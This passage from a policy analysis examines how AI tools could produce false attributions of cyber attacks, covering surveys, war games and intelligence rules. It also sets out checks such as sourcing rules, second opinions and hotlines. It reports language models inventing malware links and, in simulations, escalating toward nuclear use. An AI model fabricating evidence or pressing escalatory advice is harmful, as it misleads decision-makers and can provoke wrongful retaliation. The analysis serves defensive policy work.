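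After a cyber attack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose a response that Sukin and Hedgecock counted as escalation, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from their definition of escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyber attack with armed force, or if it answered an attack by insurgents by targeting the state behind them. Cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate under this definition, because the attack was already armed and already came from a state.

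Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' choices with what random picks from the same menu would produce. These are the results for an attack by the group that Iran sponsored:

| Attack and choice | De-escalate | Match the attack | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack, cadets | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyber attack, random picks | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed attack, cadets | 43% | 48% | 9% |
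| Armed attack, random picks | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The cadets escalated more often than chance would predict after the cyber attack and less often after the armed one, so the difference is real but smaller than the headline figures suggest. About one-third of those who read about a cyber attack chose to respond with armed force, which is a better measure of the risk of war than those figures. Most of them wanted to strike the insurgents. The most extreme option, an armed attack on a state, was less popular after cyber attacks than after armed ones. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense.

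This result seems to conflict with their earlier survey, in which covertness reduced support for retaliation. But the later survey measured whether the response went beyond the original attack, which is easy to do when a cyber attack is small. The cadets also knew who had carried out the attack, though not the role of a possible sponsor, so their situation was closer to a confident attribution than to an uncertain one. The scenario also involved twelve casualties, making it far worse than most incidents in the dispute records.

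The result most relevant to false attribution concerns the group with no named sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock asked the 245 cadets who read about it to guess whether a state was behind it. The only clue in the description was that the group had crossed the Somali border, but 58 percent named a state. Iran came first with 44 guesses, followed by China with 29, Russia with 20 and Somalia with 9. With so little evidence, the cadets turned to commonly suspected states, much as a language model might.

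Only 8 percent of them wanted to act on these guesses by retaliating against the state they had named, while 72 percent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents. One cadet who read about the Iranian-sponsored group worried that the United States could not necessarily prove the connection and would seem "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran. People evidently distinguish a suspicion from a finding, which protects innocent states from retaliation. An AI tool that wrote the same suspicion into an intelligence report would remove some of that protection.

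Cadets, like military officers, are more hawkish than civilians, and no cadet would decide whether to go to war. But junior officers help choose targets in the field, and in the Chinese ship incident a military command was preparing to act on a single report.

### War games with people

War games are closer than surveys to how governments work. Players are put in teams, given roles and made to argue about a decision for hours, whereas survey respondents each read a paragraph and choose from a list of answers. Sukin and Hedgecock report that Jacquelyn Schneider studied games at the US Naval War College and found that officers were cautious about choosing cyber strategies because they feared retaliation. The Monkey Cage describes games in which players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

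Critics dispute how much such results reveal. The Institute for Defense Analyses examined a brief by Jensen and Valeriano that drew on simulations and surveys to argue that cyber options can help calm deadly disputes. The institute called this claim an extrapolation because the underlying research was not designed to test whether cyber operations de-escalate a military crisis. If players choose a cyber option from a menu that also includes bombing, their choice shows that they prefer it to bombing, but not how the other side would respond.

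The largest game was an experiment with 580 players in 115 teams, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a region between them. The teams faced one low-intensity crisis and one high-intensity crisis. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a weakness. Some teams had both and some had neither.

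They then recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, raised their nuclear alert, gave junior commanders authority to launch, handed launch decisions to automated systems or attacked the neighbour's nuclear forces. Even the steps short of using nuclear weapons make a nuclear war more likely.

The weakness did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them. The secret way in had a worse effect, because it made teams overconfident and encouraged them to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Some teams with a weakness also tried to manage it by delegating launch authority or relying on automation, which raises the chance of an accidental launch.

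Schneider and colleagues connect this to a wider argument about misplaced certainty, that leaders go to war because they are too sure of something rather than because they fear what they don't know. A false attribution with a high confidence level is also misplaced certainty. The parallel is partial because the players were overconfident about what their own weapon could do, not about who had attacked them. The experiment did not vary the quality of the attribution, and its two-country scenario gave players one obvious opponent to blame.

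### Language models as advisers and players

A government that uses language models to identify an attacker may also ask them what to do next. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind of advice in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, putting five models in charge of imaginary countries. One starting scenario was a cyber attack. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

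Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular decisions. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and in nearly every game at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

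These games show that a model's advice can be more aggressive than a person's, but the results depend heavily on the rules, and nothing real is at stake in a simulation. The games also don't test attribution, because the players already know who their opponent is. False attribution and aggressive advice could combine to make a crisis worse. If the same model invented the link to country B and then drafted the options for a response, those options would be based on its mistake, and a minister might take the consistency between the two documents as a sign that both were sound.

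### A confident mistake during a war

Whether states would show similar restraint after a false attribution depends on why they have held back so far. If they held back because they doubted who was responsible, an invented link that looked like a firm finding would remove that doubt. If they held back because the damage was small, they might do the same after another minor attack, whoever they blamed, but not after one that killed people. And if they were reluctant to start a war, that reluctance would do little to restrain a government already fighting one, as Israel was in 2019.

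In peacetime, at least two of these reasons would usually still apply. A government that wrongly blamed a rival for the wiper in its port would probably impose sanctions, expel diplomats or launch a limited cyber operation. The rival would probably protest, and perhaps respond in the same way. The dispute records, most of the surveys and the Albanian case support this prediction. About one-third of the cadets who read about a cyber attack chose armed force, but they were reacting to a dozen casualties and bore no responsibility for the outcome. The dispute records are therefore the better guide to an attack that only destroys data.

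During a war, wrongly blaming a country that has stayed out of the fighting could bring it in, while wrongly blaming an enemy that the state is already bombing may just add another target. A country that supplies or advises the enemy is especially easy to suspect. Surveys of the public are weak evidence of how a state would decide to respond, because a military command could act before voters heard of the attack. Dispute records are also weak evidence, since most of their entries are acts of espionage or brief disruptions.

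The evidence conflicts most sharply over nuclear weapons. Acton fears that a state might act early because it believed its nuclear forces were under cyber attack, but teams in the game by Schneider and colleagues did not use nuclear weapons early when their command systems had a weakness. This is good evidence that fear of a weakness is not enough to prompt early nuclear use. It is weaker evidence of how a government would act after finding malware in its early-warning network and receiving a report that blamed its opponent. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that complex networks, which mix nuclear and ordinary military functions, raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. In such a network, working out what the malware does could take longer than leaders are willing to wait. An AI tool could name a culprit within minutes, well before anyone had established whether the malware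 was there to spy or to destroy.

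## Rules for intelligence analysis and for responding to attacks

An analyst normally has to name a culprit in a report that follows written rules before the name reaches a president or prime minister. The best-known rules are the numbered directives of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers how analysts should reason and write.

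### What an analyst has to write

Directive 203 contains nine standards, and four of them bear most directly on attribution:

- Analysts must describe how good and how credible their sources are, including the age of the information and any chance of deception.
- They must explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and why.
- They must separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.
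- They must assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious results.

The other five standards cover relevance to the reader, clear logic, changes from earlier analysis, accuracy, and charts or maps where they help. Under the accuracy standard, analysts must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

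Intelligence analysts disagreed about what words for probability meant long before these standards existed. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote the estimate, had in mind a chance of about 65 percent, but colleagues who had agreed to the wording gave him figures from 20 to 80 percent. ODNI now makes analysts choose from a fixed set of terms for probability. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts, publishes a similar scale called the Probability Yardstick.

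| American terms | Chance | British term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
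| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The American and British scales differ most in the middle. The British scale leaves gaps between its bands and has no term for an even chance. A 44 percent probability is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming.

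Fixed terms also don't correct a wrong number. In the port example, the correct probability that country B was responsible is 50 percent, or a "roughly even chance". Counting one report three times raised it to 84 percent, for which "very likely" is the right term even though the number is wrong.

Likelihood refers to the event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, because the behaviour of coins is well understood. On the first day after a cyber attack, the same analyst might think B a likely culprit but have low confidence in that estimate. Readers tend to confuse the two, so analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that B very likely attacked the port."

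Directive 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used different criteria. The US guide to attribution comes close to treating confidence as a probability, since it defines high confidence as belief beyond a reasonable doubt. A minister could therefore take "moderate confidence" as either a description of the evidence or a moderate probability of guilt.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also requires an endnote whenever a specific judgement, alternative or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator and date, an identifier for retrieving it and, where they apply, its title and page number. Analysts should cite the most original source available in a usable form. If a security firm examined the malware and another agency summarised the firm's report, the endnote should normally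 cite the firm's report.

### An invented link under the rules

Suppose that country A has adopted both directives and an AI tool drafts the report on the port. The draft contains the sentence "The wiper's deletion code matches a tool that Grey Heron used in 2024." Grey Heron is an imaginary group that security firms associate with B's military intelligence service. None of the AI tool's sources compares the two programs. The draft concludes that B very likely carried out the attack.

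| Rule | What the draft could contain | Would the rule expose the invented link? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources | "Reliable technical reporting from two security firms" | Only if a reviewer opens the reports |
| Explain uncertainty | "Very likely", then moderate confidence because some logs are missing | No |
| Separate information from judgement | The match as information, B's guilt as a judgement | Possibly, if someone asks who compared the programs |
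| Weigh alternatives | Two other suspects, both rejected because of the match | Only if a reviewer weighs them again without the match |
| Be relevant | What the attack means for the border dispute | No |
| Argue logically | A valid argument from a false premise | No |
| Explain changes | "Consistent with earlier reporting on Grey Heron" | Possibly, if earlier reports describe a different kind of group |
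| Be accurate | A clear and specific answer | Only once the facts are known |
| Use visuals | A diagram that joins the wiper, the group and B | No |
| Cite sources (Directive 206) | An endnote to a real report that mentions Grey Heron | Yes, if a reviewer reads the cited page |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody appears to have tested the standards in this way. It suggests that a fluent draft could superficially satisfy nearly all of them, because most govern how a report presents its evidence, and language models are good at presentation. The rule on alternatives could make a false attribution more damaging, because a reader who sees two other suspects considered and dismissed will trust the conclusion more.

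Separating information from judgement ought to help, but the tool presents "the code matches" as information when it is partly a judgement. Even when the statement is true, somebody has to choose which features to compare and decide how much similarity counts as a match.

An endnote gives a reviewer the best chance of catching an error. If the tool made up the report's number, the reviewer can find out within minutes by searching for it. If the report is real but mentions Grey Heron only as background, as in most of the errors in Qian's test, the reviewer has to read it to find the problem. Directive 206 also helps by requiring analysts to explain a source's relevance in the text when it would not be obvious to anyone who opens the source.

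But endnotes may be missing when leaders most need them. If a crisis or an urgent military operation keeps analysts from adding them in time, ODNI lets analysts send out the report without endnotes, as long as they reissue it with endnotes as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Country A could have retaliated by then. Agencies also nominate the types of report that Directive 206 covers. Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), extends Directive 206's sourcing rules to all analytic products, but a brief report from the field may not count as one.

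Agencies remove the endnotes from public versions and may remove them from copies at a lower classification. An ally that receives such a copy sees the link to Grey Heron without the reference that would expose it, and may repeat the link in its own report. Directive 206 offers a remedy for circular reporting, which is a short statement of which sources meaningfully corroborate each other. An analyst could use it to warn that three documents come from one AI summary. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them.

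A fact-checking log from March 2026, *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), shows that an analysis can follow the format of Directive 203 and still reach a wrong conclusion. Its author, apparently working with an AI tool, used that format to check a claim about the directive itself. The log has a summary at the top, a likelihood, a separate confidence level and a chain of reasoning. It concludes with high confidence that "remote" is not the directive's term for the lowest band of probability, but the directive's table gives "remote" as one of the two permitted terms for that band. The log bases its confidence on a government web page and on several "independent" secondary sources that agreed with one another.

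### Whether readers learn that AI was involved

A reviewer who knew that an AI tool had supplied the match would probably check it more carefully. ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence data they receive. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with the help of AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable.

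The United States' disclosure rule has large gaps. An agency can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. The notice requirement does not cover a free public chatbot that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The directive also does not define "substantially influenced", so if a tool suggested Grey Heron and an analyst then wrote the report by hand, one agency might add a notice and another might not. The rule does not bind Special Operations Command, where an analyst used a chatbot for the false report on the Chinese ship, because the command is not one of the 18 intelligence organisations.

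A second rule requires analysts to cite AI tools as sources. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed this standard, numbered 206-01, in December 2024. According to a Pangea Research guide for open-source investigators, the citation must be detailed enough for a reader to judge what the tool contributed, because a different model version or a reworded prompt can change the answer. When a company passes on another party's data, the analyst should also identify the original owner and any changes the company made. According to MeriTalk, the standard covers reports that draw on all kinds of intelligence. But it deals with public and commercial information, so it may not apply to an agency's own tool that compares malware in classified files.

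Until June 2026, a US framework prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning that readers would recognise. The Biden administration had issued the framework in October 2024 alongside NSM-25, its memorandum on AI and national security. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains no equivalent prohibition. The new memorandum ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. It also defines "AI incident response", which includes dealing with unintentional failures, but none of its orders uses the term.

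This leaves the status of Directive 505 uncertain. ODNI based the directive's risk assessments on NSM-25, but the paragraph about telling recipients does not refer to the memorandum and could apply without it. Congress has also required the intelligence director to keep rules on AI up to date, in a law summarised in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. A president cannot cancel that duty by memorandum, though a director could meet it with weaker rules.

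Opinions of the new memorandum differ. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House dismisses the memorandum's predecessor, NSM-25, as outdated and a burden on adoption. The privacy group EPIC objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect rights and civil liberties in practice. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, with testing inside government and commanders and agency heads held accountable. That is a fair description of the parts about buying and testing AI, but the memorandum does not cover what an analyst should tell a reader.

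The Pentagon's newest guidance covers AI purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent sample contract language to buyers, including Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The language carries out an order that language models be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model that acknowledged uncertainty would be less likely to invent the Grey Heron match. But the guidance covers what vendors must document when they sell a model, and it adds no duty for analysts to disclose that they used a model.

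Britain and NATO have published broader principles. NATO's 2021 principles include traceability and accountability, and the British Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024. Neither Britain nor NATO appears to have a public rule requiring individual intelligence reports to disclose the use of AI.

### Compliance and dissent

Outsiders cannot tell how often analysts follow the standards. Each American agency reviews its own reports against them and ODNI runs a wider programme, but the findings go to Congress and the agencies. Public research has instead tested whether reviewers can apply the standards consistently. For *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria based on Directive 203. Individual scores were unreliable even after training, but averaging several raters'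 scores gave good reliability. They recommended at least three raters for each report, which an agency would struggle to find in the first hours of a crisis. Because the raters were scoring the quality of reasoning, a well-argued report with an invented link might still have scored well.

Agencies have known about the problem since at least 2024, when their strategy for open-source intelligence called for new methods and training to deal with false information from generative AI (The Washington Times, 2024). In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities.

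Training will not help much if analysts are afraid to object. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to protect their jobs by keeping quiet. In one well-known case, the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, found in April 2025 that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. This judgement, which was very like an attribution, undercut a claim the administration had used to justify deportations. In May Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and the chair's deputy. Her office said the aim was to end the politicisation of intelligence.

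The dismissals do not prove that analysts now hold back, and nobody has published a measurement of dissent before and after. But analysts do have a clear incentive to. If leaders already blame B for the port, an analyst who questions the Grey Heron match risks appearing to defend an enemy, and risks very little by letting it pass. Pressure could also favour B if leaders wanted a trade deal and preferred not to hear about a genuine link.

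An analyst with doubts can take them to an ombuds, a senior official who handles complaints about bias and politicisation. ODNI expects analysts from other agencies to try their own agency's procedures first, unless those would not keep the complaint confidential. This process is reasonable for dealing with a bad manager, but it is too slow when a decision is due the same evening.

### The case for moving faster

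In remarks that DiMolfetta reported, CIA director John Ratcliffe argued that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". The White House argues that rivals are already using AI for military and intelligence work, and that bureaucracy has kept the best tools from American personnel.

The analytic standards partly support this. Directive 203 requires reports to draw on all relevant information and to arrive in time for leaders to act on them. An agency that can read only a tenth of its reports before a decision meets neither requirement, and the unread ones may include the evidence that clears B. Analysts who work without AI also blame the wrong party, as they did in the false report about the Illinois water pump. In the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues, soldiers with an AI tool wrote better briefings than those without one.

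These are good reasons to use the tools, but they do not justify dropping the rules on disclosure and sources, because adding a notice takes seconds and checking a cited page takes minutes. Speed and care conflict more seriously when the only real check is for a specialist to spend several days redoing the comparison. A leader then has to decide whether an unchecked answer is worse than a late one, and no directive settles that question.

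### What the law asks before a response

International law limits how a government may respond to an attack, even when it has correctly identified the attacker. Much of the relevant law appears in articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of these articles as statements of binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

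Under these articles, a state is responsible for its own organs, including military units that exceed their orders. It is responsible for private hackers mainly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations during which the abuses took place.

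If Grey Heron is a unit of B's army, the invented match completes A's legal case. If it is a gang that B merely tolerates, A's lawyers should ask for evidence that B directed this particular attack. Asking could expose the fabrication, because there would be no orders, payments or intercepted calls to support it.

International law sets no fixed standard of proof for attribution, and Britain, among others, denies any legal duty to publish the evidence. A court may still examine it years later. On April 14, 1988, the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. Searchers found moored mines in the area with serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines, and four days after the explosion American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and held that self-defence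 did not justify the attacks. It awarded Iran no compensation, for separate reasons under the trade treaty on which Iran had sued. Matching serial numbers on mines are firmer evidence than a resemblance between two pieces of code.

How much proof a government needs in practice, and what it risks by being wrong, depends on the response it chooses.

| Response | Example | What A must be able to show | If B turns out to be innocent |
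|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion (unfriendly but lawful) | Expelling diplomats | Nothing, in most cases | Unjust, but normally lawful |
| Countermeasure (otherwise unlawful, without force) | Disrupting a government network in B | B is responsible for an unlawful act against A | A has broken the law and owes reparation |
| Self-defence | A military strike | B is responsible for an armed attack, and force is necessary and proportionate | Lawyers disagree on whether a reasonable mistake is an excuse |

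Countermeasures must also aim to make B stop or repair the harm, so a strike meant purely as punishment does not qualify. They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Before acting, A must call on B to meet its obligations, and should normally announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. These steps would give an innocent B a chance to answer the accusation before A harms it. However, the articles allow urgent countermeasures without that notice, and Britain argues that a state need not always give notice before a covert cyber operation, because notice could reveal its capabilities.

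Self-defence requires an armed attack. It is doubtful that wiper malware that stops cranes but injures nobody could count as one, and governments have not agreed on when a cyber operation does.

According to the International Law Commission's commentary on its articles on state responsibility, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Good faith is no defence, because the test is whether the other state was in fact responsible. Nor could the state avoid responsibility by blaming an AI tool, since the officials who acted on its output were acting for the state. Governments sometimes pay for a mistake without admitting liability. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

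Because B was innocent, it would also be entitled, as the injured state, to take countermeasures of its own until A stopped disrupting its network and made amends. If A still believed the report about Grey Heron, it would regard B's countermeasures as a second attack.

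## Ways to catch a false attribution before a government acts

A government can stop a false attribution at any of the five steps from an AI tool's output to the accused state's reaction. Checks inside the tool take seconds, but they miss many errors that involve real names and documents. Later checks can catch some of these errors but take hours or days, and the last ones need the accused state's help.

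### Checks inside the tool

The simplest check is to have ordinary software, with no language model, look up the details in a draft before an analyst sees it. The software can search the victim's logs for every internet address and file hash, and the CVE catalogue for every vulnerability number. This would catch an invented address. But Qian found that tools working from documents rarely invent items, so most wrong items would pass the check.

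Checking an indicator's history would catch more false attributions. Meng and colleagues suggest recording when each indicator first and last appeared and in how many campaigns. A widely used indicator would then count for little unless the attackers' behaviour also matched. Such a record might have prevented the false alarm at the Vermont utility.

The tool can also link every claim to its source. In the design by Meng and colleagues, a model that names a group has to quote a passage and state the group's role, such as operating the malware or owning a server. If the passage only mentions the group alongside the attack, the model has to drop the name.

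A genuine quotation can still fail to support a claim, for example when it describes a group's earlier attacks. It may also be out of date or repeat somebody else's guess. Software that only confirms the quotation exists will miss these errors. A reader has to check whether the claim would follow if the passage were true, which takes a minute or two per claim once the report is open.

The tool must also be allowed to answer "unknown". Meng and colleagues recommend that it do so when the evidence does not directly support a culprit, and that it list what would confirm or rule out each suspect. This safeguard could fail because users in an emergency may respond to an "unknown" by telling the tool to give its best guess.

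Meng and colleagues tested these and other defences on their collection of threat-intelligence tasks. Some defences organised the evidence before the model read it, for example by removing near-identical reports and sorting the rest by date. Others were rules for the model's reasoning, such as the requirement to quote a passage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which general-purpose models made each kind of error.

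| Cause of the error | No defences | Organised evidence | Reasoning rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | 25.4 | 6.8 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| Old evidence that contradicts new | 17.5 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Irrelevant factors, such as the victim's region | 13.6 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Names that merely appear together | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| An attack unlike earlier ones | 22.3 | 19.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 |

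Together, the defences removed 84 percent of the errors caused by conflicting reports but only 65 percent of those caused by unfamiliar attacks. The second figure is more relevant in a crisis, since a serious attack may well be new. The tasks also included forecasts and advice on patching, so the figures do not measure attribution alone. They also do not show how many errors the models avoided by answering "unknown".

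In a separate test, Meng and colleagues changed details that should not affect the answer, such as a report's date or the victim's industry, and ran the model again. An attribution that changes with these details is unsound. Combining the answers from several altered versions raised GPT-5's accuracy at naming threat actors only from 89 to 91 percent, but raised its score for detecting false flags from 0.68 to 0.77. The extra runs took little time. However, the method deliberately leaves the malware's behaviour unchanged, so planted code could lead the model to the same wrong answer every time.

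### A second opinion

An analyst who reads the tool's answer first may accept it too readily, as people who saw AI explanations did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. An agency can avoid this by giving a second analyst the logs, the malware and the original reports, but not the tool's answer. The second analyst names a culprit or answers "unknown" before discussing the case with the first.

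This review could take from a few hours to several days, although it can start as soon as the evidence arrives. It would probably catch a link that exists only in the tool's output. It would be less useful against a false flag, because the reviewer would examine the same planted evidence. A reviewer who already suspects a rival may also reach the same wrong answer independently.

A second AI model could give an opinion within minutes, but it is not an independent check. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge other systems' answers. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28 percent of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

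Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 1.65 independent models, under the formula for sources that share mistakes. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, they are equivalent to 1.44. A second model would therefore add roughly half an independent opinion if errors in attribution are about as correlated as errors in these other tasks, which nobody appears to have measured.

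Checking an attribution with a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, at grading against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting, and switching to each company's more advanced models did not remove the correlation between errors. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying architecture.

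A second model is more useful for raising doubts about an attribution than for confirming it. If two models name different groups, at least one is wrong and an analyst knows to look further. If they agree, the analyst learns much less, because both may have made the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the models share. For attribution, an agency would need closed cases that were never published, because a model may have memorised the answers to famous ones.

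### Tracing a claim through later reports

Once an analyst passes on a false claim, the next reader needs to know where it came from. A notice at the top of a report is easily lost when somebody copies a paragraph into another document. A label attached to each claim would be more durable. It would record that an AI tool produced the claim, when, and from which passage, and the agency's software would copy it along with the text.

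Such a label might have stopped the false report on the Chinese ship, because it would have stayed attached when the analyst used AI again to produce the standard format. It takes readers almost no time, but it would be lost if an official retyped the sentence or mentioned it in a meeting, and an ally's computers may not be able to read it. No one appears to have published a test of how often such labels last through a real chain of reports.

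Someone therefore also has to trace the reports by hand. Before leaders meet, an official can list every report that names the suspect and, next to each, the original observation it depends on, such as a log entry or an intercepted call. Reports with the same origin count as one. In the port example, this alone would have kept country A from retaliating. Software can find near-identical reports, but if two agencies describe the same AI summary in their own words, the official may need to call them to find out that they used the same source.

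Secret evidence makes it harder to trace where a report came from, since an ally may refuse to reveal its source. The ally could still answer a narrower question, such as whether its report relies on the one A sent on Tuesday. A "no" would rule out one route for circular reporting, though the report could still be wrong.

Security firms' reports need the same treatment. Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* describes cases in which the US government reportedly gave companies the information they used to accuse China, including CrowdStrike's attribution of the theft of federal personnel records. In such a case, a minister who counted the company and the government as two sources could be counting the same evidence twice.

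### Matching the response to the evidence

A government can also agree in advance which responses to allow at each level of confidence in an attribution. With low confidence, it could repair the damage, block the attackers' access and question the suspected state in private. With moderate confidence, it might take steps it can undo, such as suspending talks or temporarily freezing assets. It would reserve destructive cyber operations and military force for high confidence. It would rate any finding that rests only on AI output as low confidence, whatever probability the tool assigns.

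Eichensehr notes that governments that publicly accuse another state face pressure to follow up with indictments, sanctions or cyber operations. An accusation made with moderate confidence could therefore commit leaders to a response that the evidence does not justify. A private warning creates less of this pressure.

No experiment seems to have tested whether such a scale prevents wrongful retaliation. If officials had already agreed on the scale, using it would take no time during a crisis. But leaders could ignore it, or press analysts to raise the confidence level to permit the response they wanted. A guilty state could also exploit the scale by leaving just enough doubt to avoid punishment.

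States do not agree on how much evidence an attribution needs. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* reports on a dialogue between Chinese and European experts. Both sides accepted that a state must substantiate its allegations, but they differed on how strict the standard of evidence should be, especially for countermeasures. Their recommendations include setting clearer thresholds and avoiding public attributions without enough evidence.

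### Asking the accused state

The United States and Russia have a line that either could use to ask about a suspected attack. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the two countries agreed in 1987 to set up centres for messages about arms control. When the paper was written, American staff kept the line open 24 hours a day, translated messages immediately, and exchanged messages with more than 50 other international partners.

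The line has helped in a crisis. On September 11, 2001, after a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon and cut normal military communications with Russia, the United States raised its forces' readiness and used the line to send Moscow a message. TIME reports that the United States assured the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia". If Moscow had misread the alert, it could have put its own forces on alert.

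In 2013 the two governments extended the system to cyber incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *The fear of a (cyber) Cold War acknowledged by a new hotline* quotes the White House as saying that this would let them send each other inquiries quickly and reliably. The United States reportedly used the cyber channel in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Since the United States was complaining to a country it already suspected, this isn't evidence that the channel can clear a country that has been wrongly blamed.

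A hotline works best when the sender is explaining its own actions, as in 2001. After an attack, state A would be asking state B about B's actions, and would learn little from a denial. A could learn more by asking for something it can check, such as the records of a server on B's territory. But if B is guilty, it might use the warning to destroy evidence.

Many pairs of states have no such line, and the United Nations has tried to fill the gap with a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts. States agreed to create it in 2022 and launched it in May 2024, with contacts from 92 states (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). The UN's disarmament office sent the first test message that June and asked for a reply within 24 hours. The first simulation exercise followed in March 2025.

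The directory now belongs to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on July 20–24, 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Russia's delegate said that 125 states had joined the directory, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. That would leave 68 of the UN's 193 members outside it.

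Several delegates doubted that the contacts would work under pressure. Russia's delegate complained of "dead contacts", technical contacts who were not always available, and governments that ignored Russian requests for political reasons. Russia presents the directory as an alternative to public accusations, many of which concern its own hackers, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way. But Argentina's delegate also said that test messages would not suffice unless states trusted the directory enough to use it. Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that in small administrations the same few officials often run every such channel.

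States have not agreed on a standard message either. Thailand suggested adding fields for urgency and confidentiality, which an urgent question about a power cut would need. Dominioni reports that some states also objected to using the directory for political assessments of other states' conduct. There appears to be no public account of a state using the directory to correct a false attribution.

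### An international attribution body

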